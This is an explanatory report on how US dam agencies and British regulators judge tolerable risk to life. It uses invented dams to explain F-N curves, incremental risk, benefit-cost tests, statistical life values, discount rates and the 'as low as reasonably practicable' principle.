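Morrill-Winter and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a town that has no flood protection. Planners can leave it as it is, dig a bypass channel or build a levee.

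| Option | Expected deaths per year, all flooding | Deaths in a flood without a breach | Deaths if the levee breaches | Incremental deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 4 | 60 | | 0 |
| Bypass | 2 | 30 | | 0 |
| Levee | 1 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

The levee saves the most lives, cutting expected deaths from 4 a year to 1. But a breach would kill 75 people, 15 more than the flood would have killed without a levee. Seventy of those 75 deaths count as incremental.

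The slides don't give the chance of a breach, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Those figures are consistent with a flood about once in 15 years, because one-fifteenth of 60 is 4 and one-fifteenth of 30 is 2. For its total to be 1 death a year, the levee would have to breach in about one in seven of these floods. Breaches would then add about 0.67 expected deaths a year, more than 600 times the limit of 0.001. To meet the limit, the levee's yearly chance of breaching would have to be below about 1 in 70,000.

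So the option that prevents the most deaths could fail the guidelines badly, while doing nothing would have no incremental risk, despite 4 deaths a year. The limits alone would be a poor guide to whether to build the levee. They are better suited to deciding how well to build it, because the Corps is responsible for a breach but not for rain.

The Corps has ways to avoid the perverse result. It calls the incremental and non-breach risks combined the *residual risk*. It sets no target for this total, but planners count any reduction in it as a benefit when they compare options. Morrill-Winter and colleagues advise, "Just try to do some good!" The 2022 bulletin also has a "do no harm" principle that a design should not leave people at more risk than they face now. The levee would pass that test if measured by total deaths.

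For dams, the US Army Corps of Engineers requires engineers to plot the non-breach risk on a separate chart, with a reference line that is not a limit. The chart shows residents that a valley can flood even when the dam works perfectly, and it helps designers notice when a repair would make ordinary floods worse. Reclamation's Dam Safety Office concentrates on dam failures, and the agency handles non-breach risk elsewhere.

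### How to draw an F-N curve

The regulation's main test of societal risk uses an *F-N curve*. For each number of deaths $N$, the curve gives the yearly probability $F$ of a failure that kills $N$ or more people. If failure mode $i$ has yearly probability $p_i$ and would kill $d_i$ people, then

$$F(N) = \sum_{i\,:\,d_i \ge N} p_i$$

For the invented embankment, only the earthquake would kill more than 150 people, so the curve is at 0.000002 from 151 to 300 deaths. Overtopping would kill 150, so from 41 to 150 deaths engineers add its probability of 0.00001, which gives 0.000012. Internal erosion would kill 40 and has a probability of 0.00005, so from 1 to 40 deaths all three failure modes count and the curve is at 0.000062, the failure probability of the whole dam.

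The societal limit is a line set at an annual probability of 0.001 divided by the number of deaths. It falls from 1 in 1,000 for one death to 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths. The Corps adapted the line from Australian guidelines. According to the training slides, the reason for its position is "mostly precedent and equity".

| Number of deaths | Failure modes that count | Height of the curve | Height of the limit at the upper end of the range | Result |
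|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | All three | 0.000062 | 0.000025 (at 40) | Above |
| 41 to 150 | Overtopping, earthquake | 0.000012 | 0.0000067 (at 150) | Above |
| 151 to 300 | Earthquake | 0.000002 | 0.0000033 (at 300) | Below |

Each step of the curve is flat while the limit keeps falling, so a step is highest relative to the limit at its right-hand end. The embankment's curve is above the limit from 17 to 40 deaths and again from 84 to 150. The dam fails the test because the curve has to be below the limit everywhere.

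The words "or more" matter at the end of a step. Textbooks usually plot the probability of *more than* $N$ deaths, which at 150 would be only 0.000002 because that excludes a failure that kills exactly 150 people. The US Army Corps of Engineers notes that the difference between the two definitions is subtle but in some cases important.

### F-N curves and Reclamation's chart

On Reclamation's f-N chart, the same dam appears as three separate points, with erosion and overtopping above the line and the earthquake below it. The two formats lead to the same conclusion here. They differ more when several failure modes would each kill about the same number of people, and each falls below the limit but together they exceed it. An F-N curve adds them up, whereas on Reclamation's chart the engineer can see the problem only from the marker for the whole dam.

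An F-N curve can also show that the same failure would be much worse at night. Suppose internal erosion would kill 20 people by day, when most residents are awake or away, and 80 at night, and that a third of failures would happen at night. The average is 40, the figure in the table. The Corps draws its curve from all combinations of failure mode and circumstances, so it would show the night-time failure as a separate step. The chance of 80 or more deaths would then be about 0.000029, more than double the limit at that point. If the curve used only the average of 40, it would put that chance at 0.000012.

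However, an F-N curve doesn't show which failure mode needs attention. The first step of the embankment's curve combines three failure modes, and a reader can't see that erosion accounts for four-fifths of its height. This is probably the main reason Reclamation doesn't use F-N curves. Its teams choose repairs one failure mode at a time and have to argue for each in a dam safety case, so they need a chart that separates the failure modes. The Corps addresses this by requiring its engineers to analyse each failure mode separately, alongside the curve.

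The 2014 regulation also limits the expected deaths to 0.001 a year, as Reclamation does. This limit is the stricter of the two. Every failure that kills $N$ or more people contributes at least $N$ deaths to the expected total, so

$$N \times F(N) \le \text{annualized life loss}$$

If the annualized life loss is below 0.001, $F(N)$ must be below $0.001/N$ for every $N$, and the dam can't break the societal limit.

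A dam can meet the limit on the F-N chart and still exceed the limit on expected deaths. Suppose the Corps partly repaired the embankment, so that the probability of failure fell to 0.00001 for erosion and 0.000004 for overtopping and stayed at 0.000002 for an earthquake. The curve would be at 0.000016 up to 40 deaths, 0.000006 up to 150 and 0.000002 up to 300, which is below the limit at every point. But the expected deaths would be 0.0016 a year, which is above the limit. Since any dam that meets the limit on expected deaths also meets the F-N limit, the chart adds no further test for such a dam, although the curve still shows how the risk is spread between small disasters and large ones.

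To display the expected deaths, the US Army Corps of Engineers plots the dam's total failure probability against the average number of deaths per failure, which is 66 for the embankment. Reclamation has abandoned this average as uninformative. It does not distort the comparison with the sloping line, because a dam is above that line exactly when its expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. Newer Corps guidance relies more heavily on the average. The 2022 appendix refers to the "average loss of life", and the 2020 slides include an instruction for planners to use an f-N chart.

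### Exceptional circumstances

In 2014 the US Army Corps of Engineers instructed its staff to reduce a dam's risk to the limit "regardless of cost considerations", and then to reduce it further as long as that was practicable. It based the first step on equity, the principle that everyone has a right to a basic level of protection. Efficiency, which means getting the greatest benefit from the available money, was to apply only to reductions below the limit.

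The Corps' exception was for dams with special benefits to society at large. The government, acting for society, might tolerate a risk above the limit if such a dam's failure would be disastrous but very unlikely, and the owner had already taken all the measures that good current practice calls for.

The 2022 version was looser. The US Army Corps of Engineers allowed an exception when reducing the risk to a tolerable level would be impossible or impractical, and explained "impractical" as "costs exceed the benefits". Taken literally, this would let a net-benefit test override the limit, since any dam above the line could qualify if its repair cost more than it was worth. In 2014, the Corps had told its staff to ignore cost until they had brought the risk down to the line.

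Two requirements narrow the exception. The Corps normally needs a study detailed enough to compare full repair options before it can claim the exception, and the risk from failures that happen before water reaches the top of the dam should be no more than a tenth of the risk from overtopping. The Corps is presumably more worried about a dam that breaks without warning on a dry day than about one that an enormous flood destroys after people have had time to leave.

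The first invented dam does not meet the second requirement, so it does not qualify for the exception even though its $40 million repair failed the net-benefit test. Erosion accounts for 0.01 expected deaths a year there, and overtopping for only 0.002. The Corps would have to reduce the erosion risk to 0.0002, a fiftieth of its present level, before it could use the exception to leave the remaining risk alone.

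The US Army Corps of Engineers also lets risk estimates justify a weaker design, which Reclamation forbids. In 2022 it said that a risk assessment could support a factor of safety (a structure's strength divided by the load it has to bear) either above or below the usual minimum. Dam safety officers at two levels must approve any departure from a mandatory standard in writing, and a national oversight group must agree.

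### Failures that could kill a thousand people

The Corps is more cautious about estimates for the largest disasters. In 2022 it said that before calling a risk tolerable, it would look closely at any case with an average of 1,000 or more deaths and a yearly probability of 1 in a million or less, because methods for estimating such small probabilities are limited. A dam with an estimated 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing 5,000 people would be below the societal line if the line extended that far, but would still get this scrutiny. Reclamation would simply place it below the flat part of its own line.

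Under the 2014 regulation, such a case requires an official review of the benefits and risks. The US Army Corps of Engineers checks how much confidence the estimate deserves, whether engineers have searched properly for failure modes, and whether the dam fully complies with the agency's essential engineering guidelines. Headquarters then decides the case on its merits. The regulation is inconsistent about when a review is required. Its paragraph on the F-N curve requires one whenever a failure could kill 1,000 people, whatever the probability, but its paragraph on expected deaths requires one only if the failure probability is also below 1 in a million.

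The 2022 version's use of an average creates another gap. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 20 people and a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 2,000. The average is about 40 deaths per failure, far below 1,000, and the expected deaths are 0.0004 a year, well below the limit. Anyone who looked only at the average could miss the failure that would kill 2,000 people. An F-N curve would show it as a separate step at the far right.

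## The case for deciding by net benefits

The hypothetical embankment dam above the small town exceeds the limit on expected deaths that both agencies use, so engineers at either one would start looking for ways to repair it. An economist would first ask what the repair would cost and what else the agency could do with the money, and might conclude that the agency should leave the dam as it is.

Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, describe the aim of benefit-cost analysis as "doing more good than harm". Both men worked from 2001 to 2006 at the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Graham ran it. They write mainly about regulations, but their reasoning also applies to dams, because repairing a dam also means spending money to prevent deaths.

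### What else the money could buy

Suppose a dam program spends up to $100 million to prevent one expected death, while a highway program stops at $5 million. Moving $100 million from dams to highways would result in one more death below a dam and twenty fewer on the roads. Moving more money would keep saving lives until both programs had the same spending limit per death prevented. Economists therefore want agencies to value an expected death equally wherever it occurs, because doing so saves the most lives for a given total budget.

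An agency that enforces a fixed limit will usually break this rule, because one dam may need $2 million of work to meet the limit and another $200 million. Graham and Noe cite a 1996 study of such uneven spending, in which Tammy Tengs and Graham estimated that moving life-saving money to where it did the most good could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost.

That figure is thirty years old, and it assumes that someone can move money freely between programs. Reclamation can't spend its dam-safety budget on highway barriers. If it left a dam unrepaired, Congress might spend the savings on something that saved no lives.

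The argument is stronger within one agency's own dams, where managers choose which projects to fund. Suppose an agency has $60 million. It could repair the embankment and cut every failure probability there to a tenth of its current value, which would prevent about 0.0037 expected deaths a year. Or it could spend $1 million at each of 60 other dams that are already below the limits, preventing 0.0004 expected deaths a year at each and 0.024 in total, more than six times as many. Managers who considered only which dams were above the limits would still choose the embankment.

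Graham and Noe borrow the term "tunnel vision" from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, to describe an agency pursuing its own mission too single-mindedly. The Bureau of Reclamation has tried to guard against this. In its 2011 rationale, it let a dam that was cheap and easy to fix go ahead of an expensive one with the same priority rating. It also considered costs when it chose its limit on failure probability. An economist could still object that Reclamation weighed those costs once for all its dams, even though costs differ so much from dam to dam.

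### Putting a price on deaths and on time

To apply the net-benefit test, analysts need a value for a statistical life and a discount rate. The agency pays for a repair now, but the benefits come over many years, so analysts *discount* them, counting each benefit for less the later it arrives.

Federal agencies use very similar values for a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The increase from $9.1 million for 2012 reflects adjustments for prices and real income growth. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate as $14.1 million. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance in February, partly because the guidance differed from other agencies' practice.

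The Environmental Protection Agency, however, has stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules. In Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists call the agency's reasons "unsupported". The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes decades of broad agreement, across administrations, on valuing lives in money, and warns that the practice is in danger. For a dam, leaving out the value of lives could leave most of the benefits of a repair uncounted.

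Many people find discounting future deaths harder to accept than putting a dollar value on them. At 3 percent a year, preventing a death in 100 years counts for about one-nineteenth as much as preventing one today. At 7 percent, it counts for less than one eight-hundredth as much. The usual defence is that $13 million invested at 3 percent would grow to about $250 million in a century, enough to prevent 19 deaths at the same price. But this helps people in the next century only if someone invests the money and spends it on their safety.

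The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has changed its recommended discount rate several times. Graham and Noe recount that it first recommended 10 percent, then 7, then both 3 and 7 from 2003, and a single rate of 2 percent in 2023. The executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to replace the 2023 version of its Circular A-4 with the version of September 17, 2003, which is now in force.

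OMB (2003) wrote its circular for agencies that issue regulations, so the circular doesn't directly govern decisions to repair dams. OMB (2026) also publishes rates for cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of ways to reach the same goal. The rate for periods of 30 years or more is 2.0 percent after inflation, but OMB says these rates don't apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. Federal water projects have their own planning rate, which was 3.00 percent before it rose for the year ending September 30, 2026, according to PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning*. For a dam, 3 percent is therefore a reasonable starting rate.

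### A $60 million repair

The embankment has a failure probability of 0.000062 a year and 0.0041 expected deaths a year. Suppose that a $60 million repair would cut each failure probability to a tenth, that any failure would do $500 million of damage, and that a statistical life is worth $13 million, a little less than the current official values. The repair then removes nine-tenths of the expected losses:

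$$0.9 \times (0.0041 \times \$13\text{ million} + 0.000062 \times \$500\text{ million}) \approx \$76{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Avoided deaths account for about $48,000 of this and avoided damage for $28,000. If the benefits continue forever, their present value is the annual total divided by the discount rate of 0.03, or about $2.5 million. The repair costs about 24 times as much, so it returns roughly four cents in benefits for each dollar spent.

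It still fails under different assumptions. The table gives the present value of the benefits at three discount rates and for a failure that does ten times as much damage.

| Discount rate | Benefits if a failure does $500 million of damage | Benefits if a failure does $5 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.8 million | $16.3 million |
| 3% | $2.5 million | $10.9 million |
| 7% | $1.1 million | $4.7 million |

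A failure would have to cause about $31 billion of damage for the benefits to reach $60 million at a 3 percent discount rate. The Teton Dam failure caused around $400 million of damage in 1976, or roughly $2 billion in today's prices. If the damage stayed at $500 million, the value of a statistical life would have to be about $480 million to produce the same benefits.

Graham and Noe note that many environmental economists support a discount rate that declines over time for benefits lasting many decades. Using 3 percent for the first 50 years and 1 percent after that would raise the benefits only to about $3.7 million.

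The repair's benefits fall so far short of its cost because the dam is already unlikely to fail. All three failure probabilities would have to be about 24 times higher for the repair to break even, which would mean a failure about once in 680 years. A dam's risk can therefore be far above the agencies' limits and still not justify an expensive repair on economic grounds.

Reclamation's engineers gave an urgent rating to the embankment on soft soil in an earthquake-prone area, where expected deaths were 110 times the limit. But under the same assumptions about cost, damage and effectiveness, repairing it would be worth $59.4 million, slightly less than the $60 million cost.

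The $500 million may not cover the loss of the reservoir's water and power, and nobody has priced the grief of a town that loses 150 people. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the repair will last forever and need no maintenance.

A cheaper measure might pass the cost-benefit test. A $500,000 warning system that halved the deaths in any failure would have benefits worth about $890,000, so an economist would recommend it. But the embankment would be just as likely to fail, and its expected deaths would still be about twice the limit. Engineers at either agency would keep looking for further ways to reduce the risk, while the economist might reasonably stop there.

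### What the law requires

As Graham and Noe recount, the Flood Control Act of 1936 required that the benefits of a Corps flood-control project, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its estimated costs. Officials had no practical guidance on comparing the two until 1950, and the comparison didn't affect project decisions until that decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) traces the later requirement for regulations to the 1970s, and its present form to a 1993 executive order that requires most agencies to ensure that a regulation's benefits justify its costs.

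Congress set no such test for repairs to Reclamation's dams, but a lawyer could argue that the 1978 Act's phrase "reasonably required" implies one. Graham and Noe argue that when Congress tells an agency to regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable", the agency should normally weigh benefits against costs. They rely partly on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that no regulation is appropriate if it does "significantly more harm than good".

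This argument probably would not oblige Reclamation to use a net-benefit test. A dam repair isn't a regulation, and the 1978 Act leaves the judgment to the Secretary. The Court also said that the words "appropriate and necessary" call for "at least some attention to cost", which is much less than proof that benefits exceed costs. Reclamation already gives cost that much attention when it compares ways to fix a dam.

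The US Army Corps of Engineers answered the question for its own dams in its 2014 regulation, which put reaching the tolerable-risk limit ahead of cost. A poor benefit-cost ratio therefore could not block a repair needed to reach the limit. Staff still do economic analysis. An appendix to the regulation covers how to calculate the cost to save a statistical life, and the checklist for temporary safety measures, such as holding the reservoir lower, calls for an estimate of benefits and costs at dams in the most urgent class.

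Cost carries more weight in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' planning rules for levees. Under the Corps' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019), planners consider whether any cost-effective and acceptable ways to reduce the risk remain. If none do, the Corps may treat the levee's risk as tolerable even when it exceeds the limit. The 2022 bulletin allows a similar exception for dams.

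Life-safety repairs therefore don't have to pass a benefit-cost test, at least when they are needed to meet the tolerable-risk limits, but they are still subject to some economic analysis. Reclamation's exemption comes from the wording of its statute, while the Corps's comes from its own policy, which it can change and has already loosened.

### The claim of the people downstream

Suppose one man lives alone below a dam that has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and that a failure would certainly kill him but damage nothing else. Removing the risk would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year, which is worth about $4.3 million at $13 million per death prevented and a 3 percent discount rate. A $10 million repair would therefore fail the net-benefit test. Without the repair, the man has a 26 percent chance of dying in a dam failure within 30 years. If he had two equally exposed neighbours,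 the repair would pass, although the danger to him would be the same.

Most people would say that the person at risk has a right to better protection, whatever it costs per life saved. He didn't choose the risk, and he may get little from the dam. Expected deaths don't show how much of the risk he bears. An agency could prevent the same 0.01 deaths a year by lowering the risk to each of 100,000 people by 1 in 10 million, and an analyst would value that at $130,000 a year, the same as protecting him.

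Critics have objected to this feature of benefit-cost analysis since the 1940s, as Graham and Noe acknowledge. The standard test dates from 1939, when the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks published it. A project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Farmers and electricity customers may gain a great deal from a dam while the people below it bear the danger, and nobody has to compensate those people.

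This concern helps explain why the British regulator set a stricter limit for the public than for workers, who at least get wages for the job and can look for another one.

The way agencies value deaths raises a similar problem. They base the value of a statistical life on small changes in risk, and EPA cautions that it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A 1 in 100 chance of death each year is not a small risk. Asking what the man would pay for protection also assumes that he doesn't already have a right to it. If he does, the agency should ask how much money he would accept to live with the danger, and he might name a far larger sum or refuse any offer.

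In this case, an economist could sensibly propose buying the man's house. Moving him for $500,000 would easily pass the net-benefit test, and if he sold willingly, he would no longer be living with a risk he hadn't agreed to. If he refused, the problem would remain. The economist could also point out that the people the agency could have saved with the $10 million never agreed to go without protection either, even though nobody can name them in advance.

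Graham and Noe address a related problem by suggesting that agencies publish a separate benefit-cost calculation for low-income people next to the overall one. An agency could do the same for the people below a dam, which would make clear who bears the risk. Managers would still have to decide what to do when the two results conflicted.

Dam limits meant to guarantee basic protection also depend partly on what protection costs, not only on rights. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2011 rationale records that the Australian National Committee on Large Dams set its limit for the person most at risk at 1 in 10,000 a year for existing dams but 1 in 100,000 for new ones. People below an old dam surely have as strong a claim to safety as people below a new one, so the difference makes sense mainly because old dams cost so much more to improve.

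The case for basic protection also supports action at some dams and not others. It applies to the first invented dam, where the most exposed resident has a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,800, more than twice the limit for an individual. It gives little reason to repair the embankment above the small town, where nobody faces a yearly risk above 1 in 16,000. Every resident there already has the basic level of protection, and the dam exceeds only the limit on expected deaths. The $60 million repair therefore needs a different argument. One could be that many deaths at once are much worse than the same number of separate deaths, though on these figures they would have to be about 37 times worse to justify the repair. Another could be that the dam is far more likely to fail than the engineers think.

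## The "as low as reasonably practicable" test

The British framework combines a strict limit on risk, which applies whatever the repair costs, with a net-benefit test, which by itself guarantees no protection to people downstream. In the tolerable region, below the limit, the owner may weigh costs but must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. The risk is then "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The American dam agencies borrowed this idea and changed it in different ways.

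### A widow's claim against the Coal Board

The phrase comes from mining law. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that miners travelled. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, describes this duty as absolute. An owner who broke it could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

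In 1949 the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" in a case brought by a widow named Edwards against the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner was excused only if it showed a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

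So the court weighted the test towards safety and put the burden of proof on the owner. That weighting may have a weaker legal basis than people in the field assume. British regulators kept the word "grossly", but an unsourced post on a forum for safety professionals, *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, claims that the House of Lords dropped it in a similar case in 1954.

Parliament used "reasonably practicable" again for most of the duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the older cases still shape how people understand the phrase, although the Act's general duties give nobody a right to sue. Inspectors therefore began using a test that judges had developed for compensation claims, and they apply it before anyone is hurt.

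The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then combined this test with its numerical limits. HSE first defined three regions of risk in a 1992 paper on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial accidents. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) developed the scheme for hazards in general and is the source of the inverted triangle that dam engineers use. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the 2001 framework.

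### What the owner may count

In its guidelines for inspectors, HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, plus any lost production, and subtracts whatever the owner gains from it. It ignores the owner's finances, so owners can't reject a measure simply because they are short of money.

Inspectors usually compare what the owner does with established good practice, assuming that someone weighed the costs and risks when the practice was set. Explicit calculations are only for cases where no such practice exists. Even then, HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. It says only that the "proportion factor" should rise with the risk, and that the owner must argue for a figure based on the circumstances.

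If several measures pass the test, HSE expects the owner to choose the one that leaves the lowest risk. An economist would choose the one with the largest net benefit, which is often much cheaper.

### The cost of preventing one death

American dam engineers put the comparison into numbers by working out the *cost to save a statistical life*. The formula comes from FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 2, Risk Analysis* (2016):

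$$\text{cost per death prevented} = \frac{\text{yearly cost of the measure} - \text{yearly savings in damage and upkeep}}{\text{expected deaths prevented per year}}$$

If the savings exceed the cost, engineers record the result as zero. They then divide the result by the value of a statistical life to get a *disproportionality ratio*. A measure with a ratio of 1 breaks even on a net-benefit test, while one with a ratio of 5 costs five times the value of a statistical life for each death it prevents.

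The best-known benchmarks for this ratio come from the 2003 guidelines of the Australian National Committee on Large Dams, which the committee revised in 2022. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 3, Risk Assessment* (2016) includes the 2003 figures and converts them to ratios using a value of about $10 million per death.

For a dam whose risk is just below the limit, the case for a further measure is very strong if the ratio is under 0.5, strong from 1 to 2, moderate from 2 to 10, and poor at 10 or more. For a dam with a hundredth of that risk, just above the level that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable, the committee demanded less of owners, and the case is very strong under 0.2, strong from 0.3 to 1, moderate from 1 to 3, and poor at 3 or more. The gaps between "very strong" and "strong" appear in FERC's version and probably result from rounding.

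A third invented dam shows how these rules work. It is already just within the limit, at 0.0009 expected deaths a year, and its engineers are considering three packages of work. The figures in the table exclude property damage and are based on a 3 percent interest rate and a value of $13 million for each death prevented.

| Package | Cost | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Ratio |
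|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens | $60,000 | $1,800 | 0.0003 | $6 million | 0.46 |
| Sirens and a filter | $2 million | $60,000 | 0.0006 | $100 million | 7.7 |
| Sirens, a filter and a higher crest | $6 million | $180,000 | 0.0008 | $225 million | 17 |

Under a cost-benefit test, the owner would install only the sirens. If gross disproportion starts at a ratio of 10, the British rule also requires the filter, because the sirens and filter together leave less risk than the sirens alone and their ratio is only 7.7. Adding the higher crest raises the ratio to 17, so the owner may leave it out.

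The result depends on the starting point. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, which makes the filter look better when it is packaged with the cheap sirens. If the engineers instead asked what the filter adds once the sirens are in place, it would cost another $58,200 and prevent another 0.0003 deaths each year. That is $194 million per death prevented, a ratio of 15, and the filter would fail.

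### The $60 million repair again

The repair to the embankment above the small town would return about four cents in benefits per dollar. At 3 percent it costs $1.8 million a year. It would avoid $27,900 a year in damage and 0.00369 expected deaths, so

$$\frac{\$1{,}800{,}000 - \$27{,}900}{0.00369} \approx \$480 \text{ million per death prevented}$$

This is about 37 times the illustrative $13 million. The repair's cost is only 24 times its total benefits, but that ratio counts avoided damage as a benefit, while the ratio of 37 compares the remaining cost with deaths alone. On the Australian scale, the case for the repair rates as poor by a wide margin. The work would have to cost less than about $17 million, with the same effect on risk, to rate even as moderate.

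But the scale doesn't apply to this dam yet, because the Australian ratios are for dams already below the limit. Like the Corps, FERC wants the risk brought down to the limit whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. If an owner could use a poor ratio to justify staying above the limit, the limit wouldn't protect people living downstream of dams that are expensive to fix.

The sequence can produce strange results. Suppose a smaller repair for $45 million would cut all the embankment's failure probabilities by the same proportion, bringing expected deaths just under the limit of 0.001. The owner would have to make this repair, at about $430 million per death prevented. If a further $5 million would then prevent another 0.0005 deaths a year, the owner could refuse to spend it because the ratio is 23, even though it is better value at about $300 million per death prevented. This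 happens because the owner must get under the limit at any price, but after that has to pay at most about $130 million per death prevented.

A jump like this is easier to defend if people just above the limit are much worse off than people just below it. That isn't true of the residents downstream of the embankment, because they all already have the basic level of protection.

### Three American versions

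The US Army Corps of Engineers treats ALARP as a requirement, so a risk below the limit still has to meet the Corps' fourth guideline, on actions to reduce risk. FERC, citing the Corps' 2014 regulation, describes such a risk as tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or the next step is "not cost effective compared to the improvement gained".

This wording is weaker than the British test. A measure that costs twice what it is worth is arguably not cost-effective, but few people would call its cost grossly disproportionate. The 2019 manual that the Corps shares with the Bureau of Reclamation does use "grossly disproportional", alongside the more general "impracticability". A Corps engineer could therefore find support for either a strong tilt towards safety or almost none. The Corps' emphasis on the *next* step also matters, as it did for the filter.

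FERC has the most detailed version, and the one closest to the British original, because it regulates dams that other people own. The owner has to present the evidence on six factors, and FERC decides whether it is convincing:

- how much the measure costs per death prevented
- how far the risk is below the limit
- the disproportionality ratio
- good practice
- the concerns of the community
- other matters, such as whether the work would create new dangers

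The most important factors are normally the cost per death prevented, the level of risk and the ratio. FERC strongly recommends calculating the ratio for each option but doesn't require a particular value. The owner chooses a defensible threshold, with legal advice if necessary. As in Britain, an owner can't avoid the work by claiming to be unable to afford it, although FERC may allow more time.

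Some of the less numerical factors could outweigh the ratio. FERC normally accepts full compliance with its engineering guidelines as proof that a dam is safe enough in the long term, so an owner who meets them may never need to argue about ratios. If community concerns are high, however, FERC says the risk would normally have to be at least a hundred times below the limit. It lists possible reasons for such concern, including a nursing home or prison just downstream, public distrust after an earlier incident, and a failure that could kill more than 100 people. A flood failure at the invented embankment would kill 150. If FERC rated the concern as high, the owner would have to cut expected deaths from 0.0041 to 0.00001 a year, and the $60 million repair would be far from enough.

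The Bureau of Reclamation has the loosest version. Until 2022 it applied ALARP only in the box it has since removed from its risk chart. It now applies ALARP anywhere on the chart, as a "second pass" after the team has made its main case for or against action. The team first concentrates on the failure modes that cause most of the risk, then looks for other worthwhile improvements, even at a dam whose risk is low.

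Reclamation will generally exclude a measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefits. Its example is rebuilding an entire spillway to lower a dam's yearly failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. Even if a failure would kill 1,000 people, the rebuilt spillway would prevent only 0.0001 deaths a year on average. At $13 million per death and 3 percent interest, that benefit is worth about $43,000 in total, which is less than any spillway would cost.

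That example is easy, but the Bureau of Reclamation is less clear about measures in between. It explains "practicable" partly as "low-hanging fruit" with an "intuitively high benefit to cost ratio". A filter that costs eight times what it is worth doesn't fit that description, but its cost might not be grossly disproportionate either. Reclamation acknowledges that teams will disagree about what is practicable, and tells them to discuss such proposals with its Dam Safety Office before making a formal recommendation.

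The second pass also covers matters where Reclamation has no numerical limit or the limit is of little use. Designers who are already modifying a dam should consider extra defensive features even if nobody can calculate their effect on the risk. Teams should do the same for temporary measures, dangers during construction, and incidents like the one at Oroville. This is a sensible use of ALARP, since adding a drain while the contractor is on site can cost much less than adding one later.

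### An English rule in American courts

In Britain, ALARP has legal force because Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable" into its statutes. The Bureau of Reclamation says the relationship between ALARP and tort law, which governs claims for damages against the federal government, is "not well established in the United States". It gives this as the reason American agencies have no agreed definition of ALARP.

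FERC is more confident, saying that the US common law system developed the concept and that courts may use it to judge whether an owner has met the duty to protect the public. But FERC cites no American case, and the test comes from an English case that depended on a statute.

FERC also mentions strict liability, which fits badly with ALARP. In *Fletcher v. Rylands*, an English case of the 1860s, a reservoir failed and flooded a neighbouring mine. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who collects something dangerous on their land must keep it in at their peril. According to FERC, most US states have adopted this principle. A strictly liable owner has to pay for the damage however careful they were, even if they could prove that every further precaution was grossly expensive. FERC doesn't explain how the two principles fit together, but it warns owners that they gain no legal protection when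 it agrees that a risk is tolerable.

Reclamation's account seems safer to rely on. An American agency can adopt ALARP as its own policy but can't assume a court will accept it as a defence.

### A hidden multiplier?

An economist could object that ALARP is just cost-benefit analysis with a thumb on the scale. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of a measure, $D$ the yearly damage it avoids, $L$ the deaths it prevents per year and $V$ the value of a statistical life. If the highest acceptable ratio is $k$, the measure passes when

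$$\frac{C - D}{L} \le kV, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad D + kVL \ge C$$

The version on the right is an ordinary net-benefit test that values each death at $kV$ instead of $V$. With $V$ at $13 million and $k$ at 10, the agency is valuing a death at $130 million. If the agency believes that figure, it should state and defend it. Otherwise, it is spending money on dams when the same money could prevent up to ten times as many deaths elsewhere.

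The algebra is correct, but some of the reasons for the multiplier are weak. HSE says that giving more weight to safety as the risk rises helps compensate for imprecise estimates. But it concedes in a footnote that the greatest uncertainties usually concern unlikely events with severe consequences. For a dam, those may be the failures that add least to the estimated risk, and the multiplier is smallest when the estimated risk is low.

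The "as low as reasonably practicable" test differs from a net-benefit test in its burden of proof. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable, whereas an analyst doing a net-benefit test favors neither side at the start and uses the best estimate. This difference matters only when people disagree about the numbers, as they often do for dams.

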